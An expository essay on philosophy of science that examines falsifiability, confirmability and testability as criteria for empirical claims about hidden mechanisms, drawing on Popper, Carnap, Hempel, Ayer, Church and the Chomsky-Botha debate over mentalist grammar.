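# Testability, falsifiability and confirmability: what makes a claim about an unobservable mechanism empirical

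## Claims about hidden mechanisms and the question of what makes them empirical

Scientists in many fields explain what they can observe by describing something they cannot. Astrophysicists describe nuclear reactions in the Sun's core, linguists describe a grammar in the speaker's head, and computer scientists describe representations inside a neural network. These are *mechanism claims*, which say that a system has certain inner parts, states or operations that produce what it does. Philosophers have long argued over what makes such a claim empirical. Carl Hempel's *Studies in the Logic of Confirmation (I.)* (1945) gave the usual starting point, that an empirical statement is one that people can test against experimental findings. This distinguishes empirical statements from those of logic and mathematics, which need no such test, and from those of metaphysics, which allow none. The difficulty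 is saying what a test requires when the mechanism cannot be observed.

The linguist Noam Chomsky discussed an example from linguistics in 1976, and Rudolf Botha, a linguist at the University of Stellenbosch, examined it in *Methodological Bases of a Progressive Mentalism* (1979). English speakers can turn the sentence "Violins are easy to play sonatas on" into the question "What violins are easy to play sonatas on?" They cannot turn it into "What sonatas are violins easy to play on?", although the meaning of that question is easy to guess.

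In Chomsky's explanation, English speakers form such questions by moving a phrase like "what violins" to the left of its clause, an operation that linguists call *wh-movement*. A clause that already has one wh-expression at its front is an "island", and in general a second wh-expression cannot move out of it. On Chomsky's analysis, the violin sentence contains an unpronounced clause of this sort, roughly "which for someone to play sonatas on". To ask the bad question, a speaker would have to move "what sonatas" out of that island.

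From a general rule and some facts about the sentence, one can deduce that the question is ungrammatical without making any claim about minds. Chomsky goes further and "imputes existence" to the unpronounced clause and to the computation that moves the phrase. He claims that both exist in the speaker's mind. He made the proposal "tentatively, hesitantly", asked whether it went beyond what is legitimate, and answered that it did not.

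### What the last step adds

Botha checks whether claims about the speaker's mind are empirical by comparing the explanation alone with the same explanation plus those claims. The added claims are empirical only if some possible evidence would bear on the larger theory but not on the smaller one. Speakers' judgements that the sonata question sounds wrong are not evidence of that kind, because they support the explanation equally well whether or not anyone reads it as a description of a mind.

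The smaller theory is also a serious position. In a companion paper, *External Evidence in the Validation of Mentalistic Theories* (1979), Botha points to what the philosopher Jerrold Katz called Platonism, the view that grammar is an abstract science like arithmetic and doesn't describe anything in people's heads. A Platonist can accept the whole violin explanation, and every judgement in its favour, but reject the last step.

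Chomsky answered by imagining that someone found a pattern of electrical activity in the brain that accompanied wh-clauses in all the clear cases, and then found the same pattern when a person spoke or understood the violin sentence, where the wh-clause is inaudible. This would be new evidence, and perhaps persuasive, but he denied that it would bear on psychological reality any differently from the old judgements. He wrote that "evidence is not subdivided into two categories", one for reality and one for theories.

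Whether the old judgements are already evidence about the mind depends on what produces them. In *Linguistics is not Psychology*, Devitt attributes to Chomsky the view that speakers derive their judgements from inner representations of the rules, by a process both causal and rational. If so, a judgement is an effect of the hidden grammar, much as sunlight is an effect of what happens inside the Sun, and a linguist can infer the grammar from the judgements. But a Platonist need not accept this view, and the judgements alone cannot establish it.

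The imagined brain recording helps Chomsky in one respect, since it at least sketches evidence that a Platonist would have no use for. But it leaves unclear what would count *against* the mental claim. Chomsky wrote that linguists, unlike physicists, keep to "abstract conditions that unknown mechanisms must meet". If no one has said what the mechanism is, a failure to find the electrical pattern could always mean that the clause exists in the brain in some other form. Botha concluded that the claims, as they stood, were not empirical. Zenon Pylyshyn (1988), in *Rules and Representations*, a talk on Chomsky's influence, judged the same move much more favorably, counting the return of scientific realism to psychology among Chomsky's most significant contributions.

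### The basic terms

The terms are easier to define with a simpler system, such as a sealed box with a lamp and two switches on its lid. The lamp is on when both switches are up and off otherwise. That statement describes behaviour, like the island rule before Chomsky's last step. A mechanism claim would be that a single loop of wire inside the box connects a battery, the lamp and the two switches. Another would be that a small chip, always powered, reads the switches and turns on the lamp when both are up. Flipping the switches and watching the lamp cannot show which claim is correct, because both predict the same behaviour.

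Other observations might distinguish the single loop from the powered chip. If there is only one loop, no current flows while either switch is down, and a sensitive magnetometer resting on the lid should register nothing. If there is a powered chip, the magnetometer should detect the field from a small steady current. Each of these predictions is a *test implication*, a statement about possible observations that follows from a claim and stated background assumptions. Here the assumptions include that the magnetometer is sensitive enough and that the box does not shield the magnetic field. A background assumption needed to derive a test implication is called an *auxiliary hypothesis*.

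In *Scientific Inquiry*, a chapter of his textbook on the philosophy of science, Hempel explains what a test implication can show about a hypothesis. If a hypothesis implies something that turns out to be false, it follows deductively that the hypothesis is false. If the implication turns out to be true, the hypothesis may still be false, because something else might have produced the same result.

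Hempel uses the example of Ignaz Semmelweis, a physician at the Vienna General Hospital in the 1840s. Semmelweis came to believe that doctors and students were causing childbed fever by carrying "cadaveric matter" on their hands from the autopsy room to the maternity ward. If so, washing their hands in chlorinated lime should reduce the deaths, and it did. Mortality in his division fell from 11.4 per cent in 1846 to 1.27 per cent in 1848. This result supported the hypothesis but did not prove it, and the hypothesis in its original form was false. Semmelweis and his colleagues once examined a woman with a festering cancer and then, after only routine washing, twelve other women, eleven of whom died. Matter from a living body could therefore cause the disease too.

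Strictly, a failed prediction shows only that either the hypothesis or one of the auxiliary assumptions used to derive the prediction is false. The course notes *Testing hypotheses (cont.)*, which follow Hempel's textbook, point out that Semmelweis had to assume that chlorinated lime destroys infectious matter. If the deaths had continued, his hypothesis might still have been true and the lime ineffective.

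A claim is *falsifiable*, or refutable, if some possible observation would show it to be false, and *confirmable* if some possible observation would support it, even without proving it.

### "In principle" and "in practice"

Both definitions contain the words "in principle". For Hempel, a statement is testable in principle if one can say which findings, if anyone obtained them, would be favourable to it and which would be unfavourable. Practical obstacles do not affect this. If the box with the lamp lay at the bottom of the ocean, nobody could rest a magnetometer on it, but the single-loop claim would be just as empirical, because it would still be clear which reading would count against it. By contrast, the claim that a spirit in the box lights the lamp whenever it wants to, and so far has wanted to only when both switches were up, is not testable even in principle, because no reading would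 count against it even if the box were on a table and every instrument were available.

Chomsky drew on the same distinction in 1978. He wrote that a linguist may be able to construct a test but unable to carry out the experiment, and that this does not affect the empirical content of the theory, which remains falsifiable in principle. This is correct as a general point, but Hempel's definition requires somebody to describe the finding. Botha objected that Chomsky had not done this. In Botha's view, Chomsky equated "empirical" with "falsifiable in principle" without saying what makes a hypothesis falsifiable in principle, and so replaced one unclear notion with another.

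### Unseen things with visible effects

Evidence can count for or against a claim about something nobody can see, though people sometimes assume otherwise. Hempel retells one of many examples from the history of physics. Suction pumps raise water no higher than about 34 feet. Evangelista Torricelli, a pupil of Galileo, proposed that the weight of a "sea of air" pressing on the well pushes the water up the pipe. No one can see the air pushing the water, but the proposal can be tested with mercury, which is about 14 times as heavy as water. The same pressure should hold up a column of mercury about one fourteenth as tall, or a little under two and a half feet. When Torricelli tried it, the column stood at about 30 inches. Blaise Pascal reasoned that the column should also shrink with altitude, where there is less air overhead. His brother-in-law Périer carried the apparatus up the Puy-de-Dôme,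 a mountain of some 4,800 feet, and found the mercury more than three inches shorter at the top, while a control barometer at the foot had not changed.

Grover Maxwell's 1962 essay *The Ontological Status of Theoretical Entities* uses an invented story to show how easily philosophers confuse being unobservable with being untestable. Before microscopes exist, a scientist named Jones supposes that tiny organisms, which he calls "crobes", spread disease. He has people disinfect whatever the sick have handled, and within ten years the death rate falls by 40 per cent. Philosophers object that Jones's own theory makes crobes too small to see and so "unobservable in principle". Some conclude that crobes are a convenient fiction. Then someone invents the microscope. The crobes had observable effects before anyone could see them, and they were unobservable only with the instruments of the time.

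Philosophers disagree about where to draw the line between observable and unobservable. Maxwell thought any sharp line would be arbitrary, because looking through a windowpane shades into looking through spectacles, then binoculars, then a weak microscope and then a strong one. Bas van Fraassen does draw a line, and according to *Expanding the Empirical Realm*, he counts as observable what our own community can observe directly in the right circumstances, so beings with sharper senses would draw it elsewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* explains that, on his view, science aims at truth only about what is observable. Ian Hacking argued in *Experimentation and scientific realism* (1983) that once physicists can use electrons as tools to change other things, electrons are no longer hypothetical, whether or not anyone can observe them.

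The argument continues in neuroscience. In 2018 Eric Thomson and Gualtiero Piccinini argued that experimenters "routinely observe" representations in the brain. Zoe Drayson (2025), in *Representations are (still) theoretical posits*, replied that experimenters infer representations. An electrode may record a neuron firing, but counting the firing as a representation requires a theory of what representations are. She notes that someone who detects rain from puddles has not observed the rain.

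Much of this debate can stay unsettled when we ask what makes a claim empirical. Van Fraassen's line between the observable and the unobservable concerns what a person should *believe* when a theory succeeds. Someone who accepts his view can agree that an experiment counts against one theory of electrons and in favour of another, and still withhold belief in electrons. Testing a claim about a mechanism requires observable consequences, but the mechanism itself need not be observable, and people need not agree on exactly where observation stops.

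### Four answers, and what depends on them

Karl Popper held that an empirical claim must be falsifiable. Rudolf Carnap asked only that it be confirmable. Botha required that it be testable in principle, meaning that it must have precise test implications and data of an appropriate type to check them against, and must not be objectionably protected from refutation. Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine doubted that a claim about a mechanism can be tested by itself, since a larger body of theory is needed to yield a prediction.

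Falsifiability and confirmability can classify even ordinary claims differently. Hempel's example is the claim that there is an unknown chemical element with certain specified characteristics. No finite search could conclusively disprove it, since the element might be somewhere not yet searched, but a single sample would strongly support it. The claim therefore fails a strict requirement of falsifiability but meets a requirement of confirmability. Many claims about mechanisms have the same form, such as "Somewhere in the speaker's brain there is a structure that corresponds to the unpronounced clause."

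Too strict a rule can keep researchers from testing a good claim. One school in Maxwell's story allows that crobes might well exist but holds that medical research should ignore them, since Jones could have found all the same laws of contagion without assuming they exist. If researchers had followed this advice, they would have had little reason to examine infected tissue with the first microscopes. Maxwell wrote the story knowing how it would end and calls it a crude parody, so it illustrates the danger but doesn't show how common it is.

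A lax rule admits claims that can never turn out wrong. Botha raised this objection to the last step in the violin example. If nothing could count against the claim that the clause and the computation exist in the mind, then adding "in the mind" to a grammar changes its wording but not its predictions. Chomsky insisted that claims about the language faculty be empirical, so by his own standard he was not entitled to take the last step if it added nothing that anyone could test.

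## The view that an empirical claim must be falsifiable

In Vienna around 1930, Moritz Schlick, Friedrich Waismann and other philosophers held that a statement has meaning only if observation could conclusively establish that it is true. Scientific laws fail this requirement. "All copper conducts electricity", for example, covers every piece of copper, past, present and future, and nobody can check them all. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in German in 1934, Popper (1959) proposed instead that a claim is empirical only if some possible observation could refute it.

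Popper meant the falsifiability criterion to separate empirical science from logic, mathematics and metaphysics. He did not offer it as a theory of meaning. A metaphysical claim can make sense and can even help science, as he thought speculative atomism had. In his simplest example, "It will rain here tomorrow" is empirical, but "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" is not, because no weather could refute it.

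### What a claim must rule out

The proposal rests on the logical point that one black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, while no number of white swans proves it. Popper showed this by rewriting laws as prohibitions. The conservation of energy becomes "There is no perpetual motion machine", and anyone who accepts a report of such a machine at a particular place has to give up the law.

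Popper called the statements that can refute a theory *basic statements*. Each reports an observable event in a particular region of space and time, such as "There is a raven in region k". Basic statements include every such report anyone could conceivably make, true or false. A theory is falsifiable if it is inconsistent with some of them, which Popper called its *potential falsifiers*, and consistent with others. The second requirement excludes self-contradictory theories, which are inconsistent with all basic statements. Both requirements are purely logical, so a theory can have many potential falsifiers even if none of the events they report ever happens.

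The definition applies to claims about hidden mechanisms because a basic statement can report an instrument reading. Popper counted "There is a pointer at rest at place k" as a basic statement. Given the auxiliary hypotheses, the statement that a magnetometer's pointer is at rest at zero is therefore a potential falsifier of the claim that the sealed box with the lamp contains a powered chip.

Basic statements are not certain either. Someone who doubts that the pointer is at rest can test that too, then test the result of that test, and so on without a natural end. In Popper's view, scientists stop at statements that are easy to check and agree on, and they decide to accept them. He compared this decision to a jury's verdict, which settles a question of fact by following rules of procedure.

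Popper therefore distinguished falsifiability from falsification. Falsifiability is a logical matter of which observations would contradict a theory, while falsification depends on rules of method for deciding when to treat the theory as refuted. Under these rules, a few stray reports are not enough. Scientists need an effect that others can reproduce, or at least check, such as a family of white ravens in the New York zoo. They must also look for refutations and not evade them with assumptions made up for the purpose. In *Das Abgrenzungsproblem* (1974), Popper modelled his view of science on how Galileo, Kepler, Newton, Einstein and Bohr worked. *Karl Popper on the Web*, which draws on his "Replies to My Critics" of the same year, says he admired them for championing bold ideas and then trying hard to refute them.

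Falsifiability also comes in degrees. Popper (1962), in *Conjectures and Refutations*, compared a theory that predicts exactly how magnetic fields of different strengths split the lines in an atom's spectrum with one that predicts only that a magnetic field affects the light. The exact theory has more potential falsifiers, because a splitting of the wrong size would refute it but not the vague theory. It is also less likely to be true, since there are more ways for it to be wrong. Popper thought scientists should prefer it for that reason, because a theory with more ways to be wrong tells them more and is better corroborated if it survives their tests.

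### Why Popper thought confirmability too weak

Popper thought that a requirement of confirmability would admit far too many claims as empirical. His example was the claim that there is a finite sequence of Latin couplets which, if pronounced in the right way at a certain time and place, makes the Devil appear, "a man-like creature with two small horns and one cloven hoof". Every term in the claim is observational, and a successful recital would verify it. But no failed recital could refute it, because there are always other verses, pronunciations and places to try.

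Some of Popper's positivist friends told him that the claim was empirical and false. He asked how they could know it was false, since no observation counts against it. He called it non-empirical, which let him reject it on other grounds.

He thought probability theory made matters worse for his opponents. Rudolf Carnap had defined a claim's degree of confirmation as a kind of probability. On his measure, a bare existence claim in an infinite universe has a degree of confirmation of 1, whatever anyone observes, because it has endless chances to be true somewhere. A universal law has a degree of confirmation of 0 because it has endless chances to fail, so the claim about the Devil is better confirmed than any law of physics.

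Carnap proposed measuring how well the evidence supports a law's next instance, as a substitute for measuring its support for the law itself. Popper replied that, on this measure, a flock of 1,000 white swans and one black one would still give "All swans are white" a value close to 1, although the black swan refutes it. "All tossed pennies always show heads" would get one half.

Restricting the vocabulary of science does not keep out metaphysical claims. Popper took terms that Carnap would have allowed, such as "*a* occupies position *b*" and "*a* makes the utterance *b*", and built from them the claim that an all-powerful, all-knowing spirit exists everywhere. He called this the "arch-metaphysical assertion". Nothing could refute it, though Popper could imagine evidence for it, such as a seer who made accurate predictions whenever he reported that the spirit was inspiring him.

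The argument about degrees of confirmation depends on Carnap's measure, which a defender of confirmability can reject. The example of the couplets is harder to answer, because if a claim is empirical whenever something could support it, then the claim about the couplets is empirical.

It is less clear that this result is bad, because Popper assumed that no observation could give anyone a reason to disbelieve the claim. In *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience*, Norton (2025) discusses a claim much like Hempel's about an unknown element, which places the element between nitrogen and oxygen in the periodic table. Atomic physics and quantum theory give a complete list of the possible elements, and that one is not on it. Norton concludes that the evidence counts against such an element but does not deductively refute it. One could say the same of the couplets, given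 what people know about what speech can do.

Popper could have accepted part of this. He agreed that a universal theory can contradict an existence claim, so anyone who accepts the theory must reject the claim. But he denied that observations can ever make a theory probable, because he thought inductive reasoning did not exist. Whether the couplets count against confirmability depends largely on whether he was right about that.

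### The logical form of mechanism claims

"There are white ravens" sets no limits on place or time, so no search could refute it. Popper classed such statements as metaphysical when they stand alone. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he rejected verifiability as a criterion partly because it would make "unicorns exist" a scientific claim.

Chemistry seems to provide a counterexample, since the periodic system implies that elements with certain atomic numbers exist. Popper answered with the history of hafnium, element 72. Attempts to find it failed until Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties from his theory of the atom. The bare statement that the element existed could not be tested on its own. In a note to the English edition, Popper added that an existence claim can make a larger theory more falsifiable, and that the whole theory, with the claim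 in it, is then scientific.

Some claims can be neither proved nor refuted by observation. J. W. N. Watkins called statements of the form "For every X there is some Y" *all-and-some statements*. One of Popper's examples is "Every occurrence has a cause". Nobody can examine every occurrence, and a failure to find the cause of one does not show that it had none. The difficulty arises when nothing limits where or when the Y may occur. "After every toss that lands heads, the next lands tails" has the same form, but it specifies the next toss, so two heads in a row refute it.

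Many claims about mechanisms start out in a form that no experiment could refute, such as "Every mental capacity has some mechanism in the brain that produces it." If researchers fail to find the mechanism for recognising faces, they can suppose that it involves more cells than they recorded, or a code that nobody has thought of. The claim may still be true, and it may be a good guide to research.

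Even a complete map of the brain would not falsify the claim "Somewhere in the speaker's brain there is a structure that corresponds to the unpronounced clause", because Chomsky did not say what kind of structure it is. The claim looks closer to being falsifiable than one that sets no limit on where to search, since a brain is small and in principle someone could search all of it.

Norton finds a similar problem in cosmology. Cosmologists assume that the universe is roughly uniform on a large enough scale. Whenever they find irregularities at one scale, a defender can appeal to a larger one, and if space is infinite, a larger one always exists. The assumption would be falsifiable if cosmologists specified the scale.

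A claim about a mechanism likewise becomes falsifiable when someone specifies where the mechanism is and what it does. Semmelweis claimed that the cause of childbed fever was on the hands of doctors and students, and that destroying it there would reduce deaths. The table compares this form of claim with the others.

| Form of claim | Example | Could observation prove it? | Could observation refute it? |
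| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All F are G | All ravens are black | No | Yes |
| There is an F | There are white ravens | Yes | No |
| For every X there is some Y, without limit | Every mental capacity has some mechanism in the brain | No | No |
| This system contains M, here, with these effects | This box contains a powered chip that produces a magnetic field at the lid | Not from the effects alone | Yes, given the auxiliary hypotheses |

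Popper acknowledged the qualification in the last row, which Duhem had stressed before him.

Researchers can move a claim from one row to another by adding or removing detail. If the magnetometer shows nothing, someone who believed in the chip can fall back on the claim "There is some device in the box other than a loop of wire", which may well be true but has fewer potential falsifiers. So it makes little sense to ask whether "the chip hypothesis" is empirical without specifying the version.

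### Claims about probability

Many theories about hidden mechanisms predict only how often something will happen, which is a problem for Popper's definition. "This coin lands heads half the time" is consistent with any finite series of tosses. Twenty heads in a row has a probability of about one in a million, but such a run is to be expected in a long enough series. The claim also implies an all-and-some statement, that after every toss another head will come sooner or later.

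Physicists constantly use probability claims and sometimes reject them on the evidence, yet none of these claims is falsifiable by Popper's definition. Popper admitted that this looked like "a fatal blow" to his basic ideas.

He also showed what can go wrong if people use such claims without restriction. Suppose that particles move at random and there is no law of gravity. If the universe lasts long enough, there will almost certainly be a period when everything happens to move as though gravity existed. Someone could say that we live in that period, and could explain any other regularity the same way.

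Popper's solution was a methodological rule that scientists should never explain a reproducible effect as an accumulation of accidents. He developed it for cases like the pressure of a gas, which physicists explain by the collisions of vast numbers of molecules. They use the theory to calculate how likely the pressure is to differ from the predicted value by more than their instruments' margin of error. This probability shrinks towards zero as the number of molecular events grows.

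Large deviations from a predicted frequency quickly become improbable as the sample grows. In 100 tosses of a fair coin, the share of heads will miss 50 per cent by more than two percentage points about six times in ten. In 10,000 tosses, the chance of a miss that large is about 6 in 100,000. In a million tosses, it is less than one in 10<sup>300</sup>. Popper's rule is to treat deviations this improbable as ruled out. If one happens anyway, and scientists can reproduce it, they should count the theory as refuted.

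This agrees with what physicists do, but it changes what "falsifiable" means. A probability claim does not contradict any basic statement. It becomes refutable because scientists have decided to treat very improbable events as impossible, and someone has to choose the threshold. Popper left the details to mathematical statistics. The choice hardly matters for a gas, because the probabilities are so extreme, but it can matter a great deal in an experiment on forty people, where two psychologists who choose different thresholds may disagree about whether the same result refutes the same claim.

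### Falsifiable theories with idle parts

A falsifiable theory remains falsifiable if we add the sentence "and an undetectable spirit watches over every event", because whatever refutes the original theory also refutes the combination. Popper used this objection against criteria of meaning but thought it did not damage his own proposal. He held that successful theories, including Newton's, may contain metaphysical elements, and that no strict rule will remove them. But if someone manages to restate a theory as a testable part joined to an untestable part, scientists can drop the untestable part.

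In a claim about a mechanism, however, the part that adds no predictions may be the part in dispute. Chomsky's grammar is falsifiable because it predicts which sentences speakers will reject. The theory remains falsifiable if we add that the grammar exists in the speaker's mind, but that does not make the addition empirical. Botha's method is to compare the theories with and without the addition. In Popper's terms, the addition is empirical if the larger theory has a potential falsifier that the smaller one lacks. The claim about the chip passes this test, because a pointer at rest would refute it without refuting the description of how the lamp behaves. The claim about the watching spirit fails because it adds no potential falsifier.

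Falsifiability can also seem too easy to achieve. Norton points out that the nineteenth-century flat-earth theory was falsifiable. On a flat disc with the North Pole at its centre, the southern tips of Africa and South America would be much farther apart than on a globe, and sailors could check the distance. Dowsing, the practice of finding underground water with a stick, is also falsifiable, and in 1986 the German government funded a test of 500 dowsers. Norton concludes that falsifiability does not separate science from pseudoscience.

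That is a fair objection to using falsifiability as a mark of good science. It has much less force against using falsifiability to decide what is empirical, since the flat-earth theory can reasonably be called both empirical and false. But it does show that we learn little about a theory's merits from knowing that it is falsifiable.

### Falsifiability as a test of experts

In *Falsifiability*, the economists Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) proved a mathematical result about whether demanding falsifiable theories would keep out people who know nothing. In their model, a tester named Alice wants to know the odds of future events, and an expert named Bob offers her a theory. Bob may know the true odds or nothing at all, and Alice cannot tell which. A theory is a rule that uses the data so far to give probabilities for the next outcome. It is falsifiable if, after any finite run of data, it assigns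 probability zero to some possible continuation.

Alice pays Bob a reward for a falsifiable theory and imposes a penalty, larger than the reward, if the data falsify it. Bob can decline and get nothing. Olszewski and Sandroni consider the hardest case for an ignorant Bob, in which Alice can test forever, the penalty can be as large as she likes, and Bob judges every plan by the worst data that could occur. If he simply picks a theory, the worst that can happen is that the data falsify it, so he should decline.

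But Bob can choose his theory at random. Suppose Alice will draw one ball from an urn, and the ball may be any of 100 colours. Bob picks a colour at random and says she cannot draw it. Whatever colour she draws, the chance that he named it is only 1 in 100, so he gains on average unless the penalty is more than 100 times the reward.

Alice cannot solve this by raising the penalty further, because a penalty large enough to deter an ignorant Bob would also deter an informed one. The informed Bob may know that all 100 colours are equally likely, but to satisfy her he must still call one of them impossible, so he runs the same risk. Requiring Bob to rule out several colours does not help, since it raises the risk equally for both.

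With more data, an ignorant Bob can do better. Suppose Alice will record coin tosses forever. Bob divides them into blocks of 10, 11, 12 tosses and so on, picks one sequence at random for each block, and declares that it will not occur there. His theory remains falsifiable, because a later block might match. But the chance of a match is 1 in 1,024 for the first block, 1 in 2,048 for the next, and so on. Over all the blocks, the chance of any match is no more than 1 in 512, and Bob can make it as small as he likes by starting with longer blocks. Olszewski and Sandroni proved that, for any reward and any penalty, an ignorant Bob can choose his theory by a lottery that makes it worthwhile to accept.

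They then compared two broader kinds of contract. In a *verification contract*, Alice may charge Bob at the start, and she pays him later if the data fit his theory. Under certain mathematical conditions, an ignorant expert will accept any verification contract that an informed expert would accept. The proof treats the situation as a game between Bob and Nature. If Bob knew the odds Nature was using, he could do well by announcing them. A minimax theorem then shows that he can do essentially as well without knowing them, whatever data Nature produces, by picking a theory at random with suitable probabilities. If learning the true odds costs anything, Bob prefers to stay ignorant.

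In a *refutation contract*, Alice may pay Bob at the start, and he pays her later if the data count against his theory. The contract based on Popper's criterion is a refutation contract that does not work, but Olszewski and Sandroni found one that does. Suppose Alice observes one swan after another and pays Bob 0.1 for any theory. Bob loses 1 if the first *m* swans are all white and a later one is not. Alice calculates *m* from his theory, making it large enough that the theory gives this event a probability of at most 1 per cent. Such a number exists for every theory.

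An informed Bob expects to gain at least 0.09, so he accepts. An ignorant Bob can again choose by lottery, but for any lottery there is a number large enough that the theory he draws has at least a 0.9 probability of having an *m* no greater than that number. If exactly that many white swans appear and then a black one, he loses 1 with a probability of at least 0.9, so his average loss is at least 0.8. He declines because he judges by the worst case.

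Olszewski and Sandroni took this as an argument that refutation is a better guide for research than verification. But the contract that works penalises Bob when something happens that his theory made very improbable, which is closer to Popper's rule for probability claims than to his strict criterion.

It also works only because the ignorant Bob is so pessimistic. If he trusted a hunch about the odds, he would expect to gain at least 0.09 by announcing it, and so would accept. By contrast, his pessimism makes the earlier result stronger, because even the most fearful impostor will offer Alice a falsifiable theory.

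## The view that an empirical claim need only be confirmable

Like Popper, Rudolf Carnap gave up the demand for conclusive proof. In *Testability and Meaning*, Carnap (1936) agreed that nobody can verify a law, and he argued that the same is true of ordinary statements. Someone who doubts the statement "There is a white sheet of paper on this table" can look more closely, then try physical and chemical tests, but there will always be more predictions to check. Laws and ordinary statements therefore differ only in degree. In both cases, people grow more confident as the predictions come true, and at some point they decide they have checked enough.

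Carnap called this growing support *confirmation*. Evidence *disconfirms* a claim to the extent that it confirms the claim's negation. A claim can be confirmable even if nobody makes the observations. Carnap's pencil was black, but he counted "My pencil is red" as confirmable because he knew what seeing a red pencil would be like.

### Confirmable and testable

Carnap treated "testable" as a stronger term than "confirmable". A confirmable claim is testable only if we also know a method for testing it, which usually means knowing how to set up a situation in which we would observe evidence for or against it.

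Carnap gave the example of a disease that produces a certain symptom in some patients and never in others. Doctors may suspect a lasting difference between people, with some disposed to the symptom even before they fall ill. If the doctors don't know how to give anyone the disease, they cannot test whether a particular healthy person has this disposition. They can only wait to see whether the person catches the disease and then develops the symptom. The claim that the person has the disposition is therefore confirmable but not testable. It would become testable if doctors discovered that everyone with the disposition has some measurable chemical property of the blood. Carnap thought such a concept could be useful to scientists even before they found a test, and he treated the choice between requiring testability and requiring only confirmability as a practical decision about the language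 of science.

Botha later used "testable" differently, calling a claim testable in principle if some test could count for or against it, even if no one can carry out the test today. The disposition to the symptom would meet that condition, although Carnap called it untestable.

### Reduction sentences

Carnap also had to explain how observations can bear on a property that nobody observes directly. The obvious method is to define the property by its visible effects. One might say that a thing is soluble in water if and only if, whenever it is in water, it dissolves:

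S(x) ↔ for every time t, (W(x,t) → D(x,t))

Here S means "is soluble", W "is placed in water" and D "dissolves". In standard logic an if-then statement is true whenever its first part is false. Carnap imagined a wooden match that he had burnt up without ever putting it in water. Since W is false of the match at every time, the definition wrongly makes it soluble.

He replaced the definition with a *reduction sentence*, which puts the test condition first. If a thing is in water at some time, then it is soluble if and only if it dissolves at that time:

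W(x,t) → (S(x) ↔ D(x,t))

This leaves the burnt match undecided. Scientists can fill the gap later, for instance with the law that two bodies made of the same substance are either both soluble or both insoluble. Other pieces of wood do not dissolve in water, so the match was insoluble. A definition would have settled every case at the start, and scientists would have had to withdraw it when they learned more. They can add new reduction sentences without withdrawing the old ones.

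The method extends to properties further from observation, such as the strength of an electric current. Physicists can measure a current by the heat it produces, by how far it deflects a magnetic needle, or by how much silver it separates from a solution. Each way of measuring gives a reduction sentence. A single reduction sentence only specifies how to use the term, but several together make a factual claim, because they imply that a certain deflection of the needle goes with a certain quantity of silver. An experiment could show that it does not.

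This matters because single reduction sentences are easy to write. Anyone can stipulate that, when the light is on, a room is haunted if and only if its door is open, and "haunted" then counts as a confirmable property. Lutz (2017), in *Carnap on empirical significance*, judges Carnap's criterion for individual terms almost trivial, but he finds the criteria for whole sentences, including confirmability, usable.

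### How Ayer's criterion collapsed

A. J. Ayer, who made the Vienna philosophers' ideas famous in Britain, tried to state the weaker requirement as a single rule. In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936) he proposed that a statement is factual if, together with some other premises, it implies an observation statement that those premises do not imply alone. He wanted the rule to exclude statements about "the Absolute", the ultimate reality of idealist metaphysics.

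Ayer's rule counts a statement as factual if, together with other premises, it implies an observation that those premises do not imply alone. The rule puts no limit on the other premises. Isaiah Berlin criticised it in 1938, and Ayer conceded that it made any statement meaningful. For example, "The Absolute is lazy" counts as factual if we add the premise "If the Absolute is lazy, then this is red." Together they imply "This is red", which the added premise does not imply alone.

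In his 1946 second edition, Ayer restricted the premises. A statement is *directly verifiable* if it is an observation statement, or if, together with observation statements, it implies a further observation statement that those statements do not imply alone. A statement is *indirectly verifiable* if it yields such a consequence with the help of premises that are themselves directly verifiable, true by definition, or already shown to be indirectly verifiable.

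Church (1949), in a review of the book, showed that this rule fails too. This version of his argument follows University of Notre Dame's *Verificationism* (2011), a set of course notes, with everyday examples in place of letters. The argument starts with three observation statements, none of which implies another: "It is raining", "The bus is late" and "The shop is open". The next step is to form the compound "Either it is not raining and the bus is late, or the shop is open and the Absolute is not lazy."

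1. Suppose that it is raining. Then the part about the bus is false, so the part about the shop must be true, and the shop is open. Rain alone does not imply that. The compound is therefore directly verifiable, and Ayer's rule allows it as a premise.
2. Suppose instead that the Absolute is lazy. Then the part about the shop is false, so the bus is late. "The Absolute is lazy", together with an allowed premise, has implied an observation statement. It is therefore indirectly verifiable, unless the compound implies by itself that the bus is late.
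3. If the compound does imply this by itself, then "The shop is open and the Absolute is not lazy" must imply it too. "The shop is open" does not imply it alone, so "The Absolute is not lazy" is directly verifiable.

Either the statement about the Absolute or its negation passes, and the same argument works for any sentence. Berlin's added premise openly connected the Absolute with something observable, while Church hid the connection inside a premise that has observable consequences of its own.

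Blumson (2020), in *Relevance and Verification*, defends Ayer's first rule by replacing classical logic with a relevant logic, in which "if A then B" is true only when A has some bearing on B. He argues that the rule then no longer counts every statement as empirical. A serious drawback is that the logic he uses rejects the inference from "A or B" and "not A" to "B", which people rely on whenever they rule out one of two explanations.

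Lutz (2012), in *Criteria of Empirical Significance*, points to a simpler repair, which is to allow only observation statements as extra premises. Ayer's rule is then no longer trivial, but what he called verifiability becomes Popper's falsifiability. For example, if a claim and the observation that it is raining together imply that the bus is late, then rain and a punctual bus would refute the claim.

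### The trouble with negation

Lutz also explains that a sentence is verifiable, in the strict sense that observations could conclusively prove it, exactly when its negation is falsifiable. This is because observations that prove a sentence also contradict its negation. Norton gives the example "All electrons are spin one half", where spin is a quantum property of particles. This claim is falsifiable because one electron with a different spin would refute it. Its negation, "There exists an electron that is not spin one half", is verifiable but not falsifiable, so it is not an empirical statement on Popper's criterion.

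Hempel thought it unacceptable for a criterion of meaning to admit a sentence but exclude its negation, because if a sentence can be true or false, so can its negation. Accepting any sentence that is either verifiable or falsifiable would admit the claim about electrons, but it would still exclude claims such as "Every mental capacity has some mechanism in the brain", which observation can neither prove nor refute.

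After reviewing these attempts, Hempel wrote in *Problems and changes in the empiricist criterion of meaning* (1950) that it was "useless to continue the search" for a criterion based on what single sentences imply about observations. Any such criterion would be too strict, too lax or both. He suggested instead specifying an artificial language in which nobody could formulate sentences about the Absolute. By the time the paper was reprinted in *Logical Positivism* (1959), he doubted that this would work either. He thought that empirical significance belongs to systems of sentences, roughly to whole theories. Instead of drawing a sharp line, he thought, philosophers should judge theories by qualities that vary by degree, such as simplicity, explanatory power and how well the evidence confirms them.

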